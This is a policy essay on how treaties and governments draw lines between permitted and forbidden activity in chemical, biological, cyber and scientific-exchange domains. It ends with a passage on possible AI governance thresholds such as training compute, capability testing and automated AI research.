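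The test of types and quantities lets inspectors check a state's claims about its intentions. A few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory could plausibly be for testing gas masks, but several tonnes in artillery shells could not.

Inspectors use three lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use outside weapons, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains those it uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Companies have to declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes.

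The ban also covers chemicals that aren't on the schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, because water companies use it, but a chlorine bomb is still illegal. Novichok, the nerve agent that Russian operatives used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, wasn't on the schedules at the time, and members added that family of agents the following year. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, the British government says that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was "highly likely" killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that no schedule includes. If the treaty banned only listed chemicals, a poisoner could have chosen epibatidine to stay within the law.

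The same statement accuses Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian soldiers. Police may legally use the same agents on a crowd, because the convention forbids them only as a method of warfare. This rule is fairly easy to apply, since witnesses can usually tell whether the gas was used in combat or in policing.

### The inspection that no state has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared military sites and chemical plants. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The organisation depends on contributions from governments, which often pay late. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that members had failed to pay about a quarter of the 2026 budget.

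Routine inspections can miss whatever a government leaves out of its declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first such formal charge against a member. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities helped inspectors search. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, writes for the Syrian state news agency that they found 42 undeclared aerial bombs in May 2026 and verified their destruction in August.

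Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, governments should first try to resolve such suspicions by talking and exchanging information, but any member may demand a challenge inspection instead. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that inspectors can then go to any site in the accused country, declared or not. The country has no right to refuse, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

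No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection, and questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre the previous year and found nothing that broke the rules. The three governments may have known something the inspectors didn't, but bombing the centre couldn't show whether they were right.

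Governments have reasons for this reluctance. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information. The accused can delay access for several days, and inspectors who find nothing will seem to clear it. The accused can also request an inspection in return. A search had already embarrassed Washington in 1993, after it insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded in the Gulf region for weeks until Saudi and Chinese officials, with American advisers, searched its containers and found no such chemicals. The US government refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

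### Germs and good intentions

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, separates peaceful from forbidden work almost entirely by purpose. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The convention has no lists of controlled agents, no numerical limits and no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

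Part of the reason is that inspectors can learn very little about living things by counting them. If a country diverts plutonium, its declared store shrinks, but it can replace a germ sample by growing more. The chemical treaty's negotiators could also back up their test of types and quantities with inspections for bulk production, but vaccine makers and weapons makers may both run large fermentation tanks.

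The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention even though it was one of the three depositary governments that look after the treaty. From the early 1970s it used a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat to hide a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the West learned the extent of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

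That year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. Russia insisted on reciprocity, so its inspectors went to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which had good commercial reasons to object. The visits stopped within a few years, before inspectors gained access to Russia's military laboratories.

Other governments tried to give the convention inspectors. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which members would declare relevant laboratories, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and riskier. Both arguments were reasonable, and together they illustrate the problem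 in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which monitoring can expose too much sensitive information before it is good enough at detecting violations.

The administration had another reason to dislike visits. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects. The CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how it worked, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to learn whether a terrorist could. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it. Officials said the projects were defensive, and the convention does allow protective work. Critics answered that a bomblet is a means of delivery, which the convention bans even for defensive work, and that Washington hadn't reported the projects in the annual declarations that members exchange.

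The American projects were probably defensive, as their small scale suggests. But the same description of a Russian or Chinese laboratory would have alarmed Washington. Without inspectors, an honest government can offer only its word, and the Soviet Union gave the same assurance while it was breaking the treaty.

### Defining risky research

The convention barely covers scientists who create danger without wanting a weapon. In 2011 researchers announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. They voluntarily paused such work until January 2013, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules the following month. Under these and later rules, a study needed extra review if it involved both a listed germ and a listed type of experiment.

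In May 2024 the Biden administration widened the review, though less than it had proposed a year earlier, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's policy, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the new rules were "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, and gave them an A minus.

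The 2024 policy had little time to operate before President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to halt "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports experts' complaints that the order was vague and could stop useful, low-risk studies. According to the University of Maine, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, applied the order that June by ending support for such projects in countries of concern and suspending the rest. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

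The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. It replaces the "list-based approach" with a "risk-based" one that covers every germ and toxin. The government won't fund a project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, weakening vaccine protection, and reviving an extinct germ. If a project has only the "potential" to achieve one of these outcomes, an independent panel reviews it and advises the funding agency, which decides. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts.

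This differs from the convention's test, because a scientist with good intentions can still break the policy. That makes sense for accidents, which can happen whatever the scientist intends. The policy also covers germs that nobody has yet thought to list. But researchers now have to predict an experiment's result before doing it, and they often do experiments because they can't predict the result. A laboratory that fails to recognise forbidden work can lose its federal funding for up to five years, so a cautious scientist might drop a safe project that resembles a dangerous one.

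SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy adds independent reviews, and the suspended projects must wait until the agencies have their procedures in place.

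Under one part of the policy, Washington won't fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, a category that includes China. This rules out a harmless study of wheat at a Chinese university as well as an attempt to make a virus spread faster. Unlike the rest of the policy, which tries to separate safe work from dangerous work, this rule separates American partners from foreign rivals. Officials can defend it as protecting American money and knowledge.

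### Which choices led to which failures

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What negotiators listed | Nuclear materials; supplier countries later listed equipment | Three schedules of chemicals | Nothing |
| What inspectors measure | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium, and enrichment | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Nothing |
| What depends on stated intention | Why a country wants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Why it has a toxic chemical, within plausible types and quantities | Nearly everything |
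| Who inspects | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody |
| Typical failure | Undeclared sites, or a lawful programme that comes close to a bomb | Undeclared stocks, and suspicions that nobody formally tests | A large secret programme, and defensive work that looks offensive |

Iraq and Syria both exploited a nuclear inspection system that started from each government's own declaration. The nuclear agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into undeclared places without a public accusation. The chemical treaty gives inspectors wider access, but only after one government accuses another, and no government has been willing to do that to trigger an inspection. Rivals that want to use a right of inspection may do better to make it routine.

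Iran's case arose because the NPT forbids the finished nuclear device but allows nearly everything before it, so a government can do most of the work of enrichment lawfully and under inspection. The 2015 deal showed that a lower numerical limit on enrichment could keep a country further from a bomb, but only while the governments concerned still wanted the deal. The NPT also lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

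The biological treaty's purpose test still works as a definition because it covers germs that no scientist had made in 1972. Its weakness is that nobody checks whether states comply. Inspections might have exposed Biopreparat even without a list of germs, but a list alone would not have. The chemical treaty suggests how to combine the methods. Its purpose test makes a new poison illegal at once, and inspectors use its schedules to decide which factories to visit first.

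All three regimes were easier to accept because they treat rivals differently or let the strongest states avoid some obligations. The NPT puts its compulsory inspections on countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the United States and China accept inspections only under voluntary offers, at selected facilities, and may withdraw material. Both governments have accepted the same routine visits to their factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. But when Congress wrote that treaty into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security.

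## How have states drawn lines in espionage and computer security?

The weapons treaties mostly cover materials that inspectors can find and measure. Governments have also tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct in hacking, the sale of hacking tools and scientific exchange, where there is much less to measure. Between 2013 and 2018, they based rules or policies on a thief's motive, a program's design and a scientist's ties to foreign institutions.

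### Spying for security and spying for profit

Almost every large state spies, and no treaty forbids it in peacetime. American officials accepted this even when the United States was the victim. In June 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had broken into the agency that keeps federal employees' personnel records. They took data on more than 20 million people, and officials linked the attack to China. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and admitted that American spies would have taken the same opportunity.

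Washington distinguished spying for the government's own use from stealing commercial secrets for the victim's competitors, and objected to the latter. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into companies such as US Steel and Westinghouse to help Chinese state-owned firms. Beijing did not accept the distinction. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American intelligence had spied on Brazil's state oil company and on Huawei. American officials replied that they didn't give such information to American companies. That rule is easier to follow for a government that owns few large companies than for China's, because in China helping the state and helping a company are often the same thing.

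Barack Obama and Xi Jinping still agreed on the American distinction on 25 September 2015. According to The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Obama asked "Are words followed by action?" and threatened sanctions the same day, as Associated Press' *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) reports.

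This promise was narrow and didn't cover an employee who photographed blueprints in an office, or freelance hackers whom the government didn't knowingly support. A Chinese intelligence officer would break it by stealing a navigation system's design file to benefit a company, but not by stealing the same file for the air force.

The American security company FireEye checked its records to see whether the agreement had worked. *Redline Drawn* (2016), its report, counts 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States, by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. Monthly break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping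 its pledge.

The last figures are probably too low. FireEye's investigators found that intrusions typically went unnoticed for 146 days in 2015, so a report published in June 2016 would have missed many recent cases. FireEye could also see only part of the world's networks. But the fall was already under way in mid-2014, so late discovery can't explain all of it. The agreement can't have started the fall, because the presidents reached it more than a year later.

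FireEye offered three explanations for the drop in Chinese break-ins: Xi's military and anti-corruption reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. Public exposure alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since FireEye had named a Chinese army unit in February 2013 and still counted more than 70 break-ins 14 months later. Xi didn't move military hackers into a new command until the end of 2015. The indictment of the five officers in May 2014 fits the timing best, although Xi's campaign against corruption may also have discouraged army hackers from working for companies on the side. NDTV reported that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited several causes, including the threat of sanctions. The agreement probably reinforced a change that had already begun.

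The hacking continued, and FireEye found that 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. FireEye admitted that it couldn't classify such a theft without knowing how the thieves used the data. An analyst told The Cipher Brief that the same difficulty arises with Japanese and South Korean conglomerates, because many of their products have military uses.

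By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking its commitment. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said so in November. A month later prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking more than 45 technology companies and several government agencies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated China's commitment, and several allies made similar accusations. Beijing called the charges fabricated. The two governments might have examined the evidence in their regular talks, but these had lapsed after a meeting in October 2017 at which both sides reaffirmed the commitment. The United States instead relied on indictments, which allowed it to publish detailed allegations but rarely brought a Chinese defendant to court.

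### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It replaced CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, in 1996 and had 41 member countries in 2013. China is not a member. The members agree on control lists by consensus, and each then writes them into its own law.

In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to their lists. They were responding to companies such as Britain's Gamma and Italy's Hacking Team, whose programs let a government read a target's messages and turn on a phone's microphone. Repressive governments had used these products against dissidents and journalists. The members wanted officials to examine such sales in advance.

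The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 definition of intrusion software was based on what the software did, regardless of who used it. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the notice of the American draft rule, reproduces the definition. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either take or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside.

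The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. They left out the software itself because controlling it might have made an arms exporter of anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border. But the controlled technology includes knowledge that security researchers share every day.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made in Japan. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that gets past the router's defences and runs a harmless command. Her program meets the definition of intrusion software, and her notes on how to write it could count as development technology. Under the draft American rules of May 2015, she might have needed a licence to send those notes to the Japanese manufacturer, but not to publish them where criminals could read them, because the rules exempted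 published information.

The draft made these problems worse than they were in the Wassenaar text. The Commerce Department proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would normally refuse one for products that could use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The department stated that the controls would cover private research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. It also asked companies how many more licences they would need, and whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research". Both were good questions, but the American government had agreed to the list 17 months earlier.

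The department received 264 comments. Companies feared that the rule would cover self-updating antivirus programs and tools that detect attacks on office computers, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Officials published answers to 32 frequent questions, which provoked more objections. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes a protest across the international technology industry, particularly among security companies. The department withdrew the draft, and in March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek removal of the controls on intrusion software at Wassenaar, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

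The draft never took effect, so it did little damage in the United States. Other members already had rules in effect. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for showing flaws to manufacturers, because its lawyers found the Japanese rules too complicated.

The American negotiators took security specialists to the next talks, including Katie Moussouris, who had built programs that reward researchers for reporting flaws. She writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that she and Iain Mulholland advised the expert meetings from June 2016. The members rejected most American proposals that December, but a year later they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or for responding to an attack. They also made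 clear that ordinary software updates weren't covered. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the exemptions because the old wording could have stopped defenders from sharing the tools they recover from criminals' networks.

The exemptions added a purpose test to a rule about software. The members kept the original controls, as Learn Export Compliance points out, so a company selling spyware still needs a licence. This was better than deleting the controls, as Washington had asked. Defenders and attackers use the same tools, as CyberScoop notes, but a researcher can show who received a report and why, while a company selling spyware to a secret police force would struggle to present the sale as a bug report.

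The United States finally adopted the controls in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) created a licence exception that covers most destinations. The exception doesn't apply when the exporter knows that the buyer will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission, and it is much narrower for governments that Washington distrusts. Officials took comments on the rule, then postponed its start from January to March 2022, according to Mohawk Global (2022).

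The controls probably did little to stop the spyware trade. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after hackers published emails identifying some of its customers. But the best-known spyware of the following years, Pegasus, came from the Israeli company NSO Group, and Israel isn't a Wassenaar member. Israel did license the exports, so the problem was more what its government was willing to approve than the lack of a control list. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, citing the use of NSO's spyware against officials, journalists and activists.

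China set its own rules on vulnerability research in 2021. They forbid researchers to share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker, and require makers to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules permit the disclosure to foreign makers that the 2015 American draft would have restricted, but they also give the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws that its hackers could use. When engineers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, they told its American maintainers, which security researchers regard as good practice. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

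### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute Chinese economic espionage. There was real espionage to prosecute. In 2021, for example, an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who had tried to obtain designs for jet-engine fan blades from GE Aviation. The Department of Justice (2021) justified its focus on China by noting that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

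That is a good reason to watch the Chinese government, but it doesn't show that an American scientist with Chinese connections is likely to be a spy, because many innocent scientists have them. Citizens of China on temporary visas earned 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and most Chinese graduates stay to work in the United States.

The department also had a plausible reason to look at universities. China has run programmes to recruit foreign scientists, including the best known, the Thousand Talents Program, launched in 2008. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that economic espionage was a significant part of that programme. A professor who hides a paid post in Wuhan may be carrying out the same research for two governments, and the American funding agency can't weigh a conflict it doesn't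 know about.

Prosecutors increasingly pursued researchers for failing to disclose foreign ties. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned what prosecutors called research integrity, mostly a failure to report foreign posts or money on grant forms. There were no research integrity cases in 2018, but they made up 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. The department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative. Two days after the magazine asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its public list.

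Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. That conviction rate, which critics often cite, is misleading because 95 defendants still faced charges, 71 of whom were abroad or missing. Among defendants whose cases had finished, more than two-thirds had been convicted. The stronger criticism is that prosecutors dropped a significant number of the research cases, and that many of the cases had no obvious connection to stolen secrets.

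Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, describes two of the failed prosecutions. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was acquitted in September 2021 because prosecutors couldn't show that he had misled NASA. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, spent 371 days under charges before prosecutors dropped them in January 2022. The Department of Energy, which had funded Chen, told prosecutors that its forms hadn't required him to report the ties in question. Some charges did hold up, including those against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, whom a jury convicted of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Program.

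Scientists could also lose their jobs without a jury trial. The journal Science reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health had examined the foreign ties of 246 scientists in the same period, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs.

From December 2021 to March 2022, Xie, Lin and colleagues asked 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities how they felt about their work (*Caught in the Crossfire*, 2022).

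| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Don't feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Have held federal grants and now want to avoid applying | 45% |
| Fear conducting research | 42% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

Xie and colleagues warn that their sample isn't random and that the people who chose to answer were probably more worried than average. The initiative also wasn't the only cause of fear. Respondents chose anti-Asian violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%) as a reason for feeling unsafe. The answers about grants were more specific, with 84% of the 445 scientists who meant to avoid applying saying they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. That is a reasonable response to a policy that treated paperwork as evidence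 of disloyalty.

Fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track moves to China, and found that departures had been rising steadily since before 2010 and sped up in most fields after 2018, although those who left were still few compared with those who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less after the health institutes' investigations, and that their papers had less influence. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their funding for several years.

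Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, and listed Chinese thefts ranging from semiconductor technology to seeds. He conceded only that grouping the cases under one label had created a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. But the shift towards research cases suggests that prosecutors also treated such people differently in practice.

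Olsen's new tests address that shift better than his explanation does. Before prosecuting a researcher, officials would consider whether there was evidence of intent, whether the omission mattered to the funding agency, and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. Researchers who corrected their own disclosures could generally expect to avoid prosecution. An editorial in Science, *The China Initiative must end*, doubted that this would change much, because the department wasn't closing any of its 2,000 open investigations.

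A House committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 to tell the department to restore the initiative's policies, but Congress dropped the language from the final bill in January 2026. Seth's *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, as saying that investigations of researchers linked to China have risen sharply, though most haven't led to charges. NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* reports that another lawyer, Clay Zhu, said officials now prefer civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. Both lawyers represent people under investigation, and nobody has published a database of the new cases.

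### Tools, motives and relationships

The three kinds of rule make different mistakes about the same conduct.

| Conduct | Rule about the tool | Rule about the motive | Rule about the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy steals a jet-engine design by hacking, for a state-owned manufacturer | Catches it only if someone exported the hacking tool | Catches it, if investigators can prove the purpose | Misses it |
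| A spy hacks a foreign minister's email | Catches it only if someone exported the hacking tool | Allows it | Misses it |
| A researcher sends proof of a flaw to a foreign manufacturer | Catches it, unless an exemption applies | Allows it | Catches it if the manufacturer is in the wrong country |
| A professor forgets to list an honorary post in Wuhan | Allows it | Allows it | Catches it |
| An employee with no known foreign ties sells secrets to a foreign state's company | Misses it | Catches it, if investigators can prove the purpose | Misses it |

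Motive is closest to the harm that governments care about, but it is harder to observe than tools or relationships. Officials can examine a tool or find a relationship in a list of publications, but they can't tell from either what somebody intends to do. When the Wassenaar members and the Justice Department corrected their rules, they still treated tools and relationships as reasons to investigate, but added questions about purpose before anyone could be penalized. A rule on distillation that required both a false identity and an intention to train a model would work similarly.

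The 2015 understanding had the opposite fault. Its motive clause was sensible, but the two presidents hadn't agreed on what would count as evidence of motive. They could have named signs such as a competitor's product that reproduces the stolen design, or a payment from the competitor to the hackers. American prosecutors had looked for such evidence in 2014. A shared list wouldn't have made Beijing confess, but it would have given the ministers something more definite to discuss than whether to believe each other.

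Chinese law also shows how far a rule about relationships can spread. In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", and seeking to join a spy organisation or its agents. That spring the police had questioned staff at the American consultancy Bain in Shanghai and detained five employees of Mintz, which investigates companies for investors. In a complaint similar to that of the American professors, foreign businesses said they could no longer tell ordinary market research from a crime.

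These mistakes did much less harm when they were caught early. The Commerce Department collected comments on its 2015 draft for two months and then withdrew the draft. The Justice Department reviewed the China Initiative only after three years of prosecutions. A call to the officials who wrote the Energy Department's forms might have been enough to prevent the case against Chen.

But practitioners have their own interests. Many of the companies that objected to the intrusion-software controls sold products the controls would cover, and if Washington had followed their advice completely, spyware makers would have escaped the controls too. Other Wassenaar members resisted deleting them, which led to a narrower exemption that Moussouris could defend to other researchers. It probably helped that the specialists had to persuade governments that still wanted the rule.

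A rule between rivals would need practitioners from both countries. The American and Soviet naval officers who reviewed incidents at sea every year had commanded ships. The ministries named in the 2015 US-China understanding were responsible for policing, intelligence and internet regulation. Neither government gave a formal role to the companies hackers were stealing from or to the engineers who could trace a break-in.

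## Where could lines in AI be drawn, and could anyone check them?

Any rule about AI models would need engineers, whom the 2015 understanding left out, because almost nobody else could tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one. People who want such rules have proposed drawing lines based on training compute, dangerous skills a model shows in tests, certain activities (chiefly using AI to build more capable AI), and certain uses, such as launching nuclear weapons. Each line would catch some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

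| Line | Harmless work it could catch | Dangerous work it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a set number | A huge model with no dangerous skills | A smaller model that gained them through a better training method |
| Dangerous skill found in a test | A model that programmers use to find and fix flaws in their own software | A model whose testers failed to bring out what it can do |
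| Using AI to build more capable AI | An AI system tidying up training code | Many small improvements, none of which counts as a new generation |
| Named uses, such as nuclear launch or autonomous killing | A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles | An AI warning system that misleads the president who decides on a launch |

### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President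 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Regulators like compute because a company can estimate it before training starts. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A high compute threshold also leaves small companies alone, since only a few firms can afford training runs that large.

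A compute threshold soon goes out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a model of the same ability would take 10²⁵ in about two years. DeepSeek's R1, which persuaded many Americans that China was catching up, took about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold.

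To keep catching equally capable models, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by three each year, which would bring the European one near 10²³ after four years. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it always covers just a few of the largest models. Lowering it keeps dangerous models covered but brings in more and more small developers. If it rises, the rules stay focused on the leading companies, while abilities that were once at the frontier spread unsupervised. Two governments could agree on a threshold and disagree a year later about whether to raise or lower it.

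Developers also spend a growing share of their compute after the main training run, some on reinforcement learning and some on inference (running the finished model) so that it can reason for longer before it answers. The European count includes later training but not inference, so two models with the same count may differ a good deal in ability. Distillation makes the count a weaker measure of ability still, because the student's developer benefits from the teacher's training run without adding it to its own total.

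### Testing what a model can do

A limit on dangerous skills more directly addresses what people fear. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he wanted regulators to block any model that passed a set level of ability without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on compute but proposed no specific levels, which he would leave to a qualified agency.

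Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what AI models can do rather than the compute used to train them, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time testers find a dangerous ability, the model already exists and a spy could steal it.

Tests can also mislead. Success in a test shows that a model can build a working cyberattack, but failure may only mean that the testers were unskilled, and another developer might later add the missing skill with a little more training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to test even if inspectors are certain they have the right model.

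Companies' own proposals don't settle where to draw the lines or how to check them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework from OpenAI for giving far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure a model or define a threshold. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts regulators could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law while keeping a different one for its real decisions.

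Banning models that have a particular skill would also take that skill away from defenders. Under a rule against models that can find unknown software flaws, the makers of Firefox couldn't have used Mythos Preview to fix their browser. When testing finds such a skill, restricting who gets the model is better than banning it. But if only one country restricts access, the delay will be limited. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026.

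### AI that builds AI

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were worried about automated research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Their companies believed they could be close to achieving it, according to the letter's text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

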